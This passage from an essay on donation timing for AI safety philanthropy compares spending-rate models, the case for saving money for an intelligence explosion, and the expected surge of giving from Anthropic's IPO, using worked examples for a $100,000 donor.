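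The training program also has less time to spare. Suppose the donor is sure that useful work will end in exactly seven years. If the testing group's reports start to matter after one year, a gift now pays for six useful years and a gift next year pays for five, so the discount factor is 0.83. If the program's graduates need four years to gain any influence, the delay cuts their useful time from three years to two, and the discount factor is only 0.67. To stay above 0.80, an organization needs at least five useful years left once its work begins to matter. (The same deadline is also a reason to prefer the testing group in the first place.)

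### Waiting for something better to appear

A donor who follows MacAskill's "watch then pounce" strategy takes a bigger risk, because she may wait for many years. In his illustration, there is a 10 percent chance each year that an opportunity worth twice today's best one turns up. Now let h be the probability each year that her chance to act ends. Suppose she sets no time limit, makes no fallback gift, and always gets to check for a new opportunity before finding out whether her chance has ended that year. If V is the value of waiting and giving now is worth 1, then

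V = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (1 − h) × V,

which gives

V = 0.2 / [1 − 0.9(1 − h)].

| Yearly probability that the chance to act ends | Median time left | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 1.38 |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.05 |
| 11.1% | 5.9 years | 1.00 |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 0.85 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.71 |

A donor does better to give at once if the chance of AGI ending her opportunity to help is above about 11 percent a year. That rate corresponds to a median of about six years, which is roughly the time left until Metaculus's AGI date of October 2032. A donor who accepts that date, and thinks AGI will end her opportunity to help, therefore gains nothing by waiting. With a seven-year median, waiting gains her about 8 percent, which isn't much for a strategy that relies on finding something twice as good.

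The one-year wait can still be worthwhile at a yearly risk of up to about 20 percent, so a donor can reasonably hold her money until the testing group's next report but refuse to wait for an organization that nobody has founded yet.

### Models of how fast to spend

Some researchers have tried to calculate how quickly donors should spend on AI safety, given when AGI might arrive. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the most detailed of those discussed here, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year she spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Under the model's assumptions, influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, while research lasts much longer.

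Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, which the model calls S. The probability of a good outcome rises with S along an S-shaped curve:

Q(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

Here l sets how steep the curve is and S₀ is the level of preparedness at which the odds are even. A little preparedness barely helps, more of it helps a lot, and beyond some point extra work adds almost nothing. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so she chooses the spending schedule that maximizes

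U = ∫ p(t) × Q(S(t)) × e^(−dt) dt.

The term p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, normally 2 percent a year, mostly accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. She maximizes the probability that AGI goes well, averaged over the dates when it might arrive.

Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should spend between 5 and 35 percent of her capital a year for the rest of the 2020s. They estimated that donors were then spending at most 3 percent.

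| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(They give slightly different figures elsewhere for the two lowest, but all are under 10 percent.)

AGI timelines matter most when the safety problem is hard. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has to spend fast to have any chance of success. If it is likely to come around 2050, she can invest her money until she has enough to reach the level of spending where each extra dollar helps more.

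Choosing the right schedule also matters much less when there is more time. With medium difficulty and a 2030 median, the best schedule did 39 percent better than spending 4 percent a year indefinitely. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it did less than 2 percent better.

These results are four years old, and some of the inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer estimated the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, which collapsed the month after they published. They also estimated all past spending on AI safety research and influence at about $365 million, less than Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 alone. Their shortest timeline had a median of eight years, compared with about six in Metaculus's current forecast.

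The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. When he later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterward. These results, which he calls preliminary, still favor spending faster than donors did in 2022, but they give little support to a rate of 35 percent.

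For a donor worried about choosing the wrong organization, the model's main problem is that it doesn't account for uncertainty about which grantees are good. It assumes that spending produces research at a rate that depends on how much the funder spends and how much research already exists. The funder can't learn anything by waiting, so the model leaves out the whole 0.95-unit gain in the example. This omission biases the model toward spending early.

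The model also assumes that spending faster brings sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget in a given year increases that year's growth in research by only 23 percent. Diminishing returns are a good reason for a whole field to spread its spending over time, but a $100,000 donation is too small for them to matter. The donor can give everything now if the field is spending too slowly, or save everything if it is spending too fast. The model doesn't imply that she should give away a tenth of her money each year.

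Dickens's two models produce very different results. In the earlier one, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to prevent disaster. Even with a 50 percent chance of AGI within ten years, the optimal spending rate in the model is only 5 percent a year in the first decade.

His 2026 model is simpler. He would like to give the same amount every year until the singularity, so if he knew it was five years away, he would give 20 percent of his money each year. If he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10 percent. If he thinks each is equally likely, he gives 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent a year for five more, if there are five more. In general, the share of his starting wealth to give in year T is

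D(T) = Σ p(t)/t, summed over every t from T onward,

where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t. With a median of seven years, he should start at around 20 percent and give less as time goes on.

| Model | Median used | Recommended spending | Value of money left after AGI or the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | 2030 to 2050 | 5% to 35% of capital a year | None |
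| Dickens, earlier model | 10 years | 5% a year, then 1% to 2% | Substantial |
| Dickens, earlier model | 2050 | Up to 3% a year | Substantial |
| Dickens, 2026 model | 7 years | About 20% of starting wealth in the first year, then less | None |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. In the earlier model, donors who survive AGI can still do good with their remaining money. Dickens had also tried a version in which leftover money was worthless, and donors in that version spent a much larger share each decade.

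In the 2026 model, Dickens gives equal amounts each year because early gifts can have compounding effects and later ones benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more. He doesn't calculate either effect, so the even split is a compromise chosen in advance. A donor who can estimate how much next year's evidence is likely to be worth could do better by comparing that with what would be lost by waiting, as the example with two organizations shows.

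### Saving money for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Manifund also disagree about whether money will still be useful after AGI. In July 2026, MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson discussed this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about unfinished research. They argued that AGI needn't be a deadline for spending and that donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion.

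Part of the case for waiting is that investments could grow in the meantime, plausibly by 10 to 100 times. Money could also buy much more later. Organizations struggle to grow today because they can't find enough good people. If AI systems could replace human workers, a donor could pay for thousands of AI researchers to work on biodefense or interpretability. For a while, donors who adapted faster than large institutions might get far more than usual for their money.

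A reader of Dickens's 2026 model suggested expecting 50 to 100 percent a year from funds that bet on AI, based on their past returns. Dickens replied that past success isn't evidence of future success. Other investors can see those returns too, and prices probably already reflect them. He generally assumes 5 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, money takes 47 years to grow tenfold.

MacAskill's main worry is that giving away money well on a large scale may require a donor to repeatedly try things, see what happens and adjust, a process that AI labor may be unable to speed up, however much is available. This seems right for some kinds of evidence and wrong for others. AI systems might check the testing group's results in an afternoon, but they couldn't learn that quickly whether a graduate of the training program would earn a senator's trust by her third year in the job.

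AI labor could also make what the donor learns now less useful. From next year's results, she will learn how good the testing group's three engineers are. If AI systems do most of the engineers' work in 2030, the engineers' skill will matter much less to her choice. She would still want to know whether the group picks good questions and whether companies listen to it. A donor who expects to spend her money on AI labor should look for evidence on both points, but most track records contain little of it.

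As Forethought acknowledges, the case is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill and Davidson want to work out how to spend huge sums when there are too few people to hire, a problem that a donor with $100,000 doesn't have.

Manifund objects to the argument even for large donors. MacAskill's draft figure of 5 percent before the end of 2029 is about 1.5 percent a year if spread evenly from August 2026, when Manifund replied. Manifund prefers 30 to 50 percent, which is 9 to 15 percent a year. Under Dickens's 2026 model, a donor would give more than half by the end of 2029. Manifund's range is therefore in line with these models, while MacAskill's figure is below nearly all of them. Dickens's earlier model comes closest to MacAskill's figure, and it is also the one in which leftover money keeps its value.

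Manifund argues that waiting can shrink a donor's share of total giving even if her investments grow. Suppose she can give $1 billion this year and account for half of all giving. If she waits, her $1 billion might become $10 billion. But many future donors already hold stock in AI companies, so their money would grow tenfold too. If that raises their giving from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion, her $10 billion would be only about 1 percent of the total. If her impact is proportional to her share, waiting would make it about fifty times smaller, and her investment returns would not offset any of that loss.

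The fiftyfold figure is too strong because it depends on the field achieving the same total each year however much it spends, and on the other donors wanting what she wants. But even under weaker assumptions, high returns on AI shares aren't a reason to wait if everyone else with money for AI safety owns the same shares.

Manifund also worries that by the time AI systems can run a foundation, people may have little influence left. A commenter on the reply quotes Zvi, who calls the case for waiting "bonkers." He expects that after an intelligence explosion people will either be dead, have lost control, or have so much money for good causes that more won't matter.

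The two sides disagree so much partly because they value different outcomes. Carol N, who wrote the Manifund essay, suggests in a reply that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. Someone who believes that may care less about preventing extinction than about steering toward the best of those futures, and could have more ways to do so later. But if the donor with $100,000 values the testing group or the training program mainly because it makes a catastrophe less likely, its work has to come before the catastrophe.

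### New money from AI companies

The expected surge of giving from AI company shareholders is less speculative than an intelligence explosion and may matter more for a one-year wait. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

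Most existing Anthropic shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, or until about mid-May 2027, and the co-founders and other large holders have to wait up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That article and Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) both report that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day.

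All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Each owned just over 1.8 percent of the company, according to an estimate from earlier in 2026. If that is still roughly true, their pledges are worth about $110 billion at the offer price, or around sixty times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, or when, and the pledges aren't legally binding. If a tenth went to the field over ten years, it would add about $1.1 billion a year to the current $1.8 billion or so. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, could also add far more than the $250 million it has planned for 2026.

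One donor who was deciding how much to give in December 2025 used an example to argue for giving sooner. In his example, other people will give his favorite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give, either half each year or all of it now. Moving the second $100,000 to this year increases this year's budget by 9 percent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but reduces next year's by only 1 percent. He expected the 9 percent increase to help the charity far more than the 1 percent cut would hurt it. He also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, before what is now Coefficient Giving started funding it.

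How much this lowers the discount factor depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If an extra dollar does half as much good whenever total funding doubles, the discount factor is this year's funding divided by next year's. Funding then has to grow by only 25 percent in a year to bring the discount factor down to 0.80. Cook and Corlouer assume that returns diminish more slowly for research, in which case funding has to grow by about 38 percent. Once large donors notice an organization, its budget can easily grow that fast.

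Coefficient Giving's experience, however, suggests that returns may not fall so quickly across the field. Its technical safety team hired more staff and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and it judged that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. The team was assessing its own grants, and it may have been catching up on good proposals that it hadn't had time to read. But as long as grantmakers are scarcer than money, plenty of those proposals will remain, and a dollar from someone willing to look for them could do nearly as much good next year.

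The new money will also be spread unevenly. Large foundations in the United States can't easily pay for lobbying, and people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares may be slow to fund groups that want to stop the development of advanced AI. Because these groups will have fewer new donors, a later gift to them loses less of its value, but they are also less likely to survive long enough to receive it.

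The same surge can be a reason to fund the testing group or the training program immediately. New donors in 2027 will want track records to judge by. To a newcomer with $1 million to give, a year of evidence about the two organizations would be worth up to 9.5 units of good, more than twice what the donor's whole $100,000 is expected to do now. An organization with a year of results could also hire people and start using a large grant sooner than one that had spent the year looking for money. The expected surge therefore makes seed grants more valuable and holding money back for an established organization less valuable.

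Planning on the windfall is risky, though. In 2022, people left secure jobs to start AI safety organizations because FTX had made funding plentiful, and within months much of that funding was gone. Anthropic is a real business with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, but The Tech Portal also reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and commitments to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Its shares could be worth much less when employees can sell them freely. Some of those employees may give less than they intended, or put the money into donor-advised funds and leave it there. A donor who makes a seed grant now should be prepared for no richer donor to continue the funding.

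She could also wait less than a year. If the discount factor is 0.75, waiting a full year is worth 3.48 units, less than the 3.70 she can expect from giving now. But if she could get half of the evidence in four months, waiting until then would be worth about 3.79 units, slightly more than giving now, and she would still give before most Anthropic employees could sell their shares. For example, if the testing group's next report is due in March, she could wait for it and decide then.
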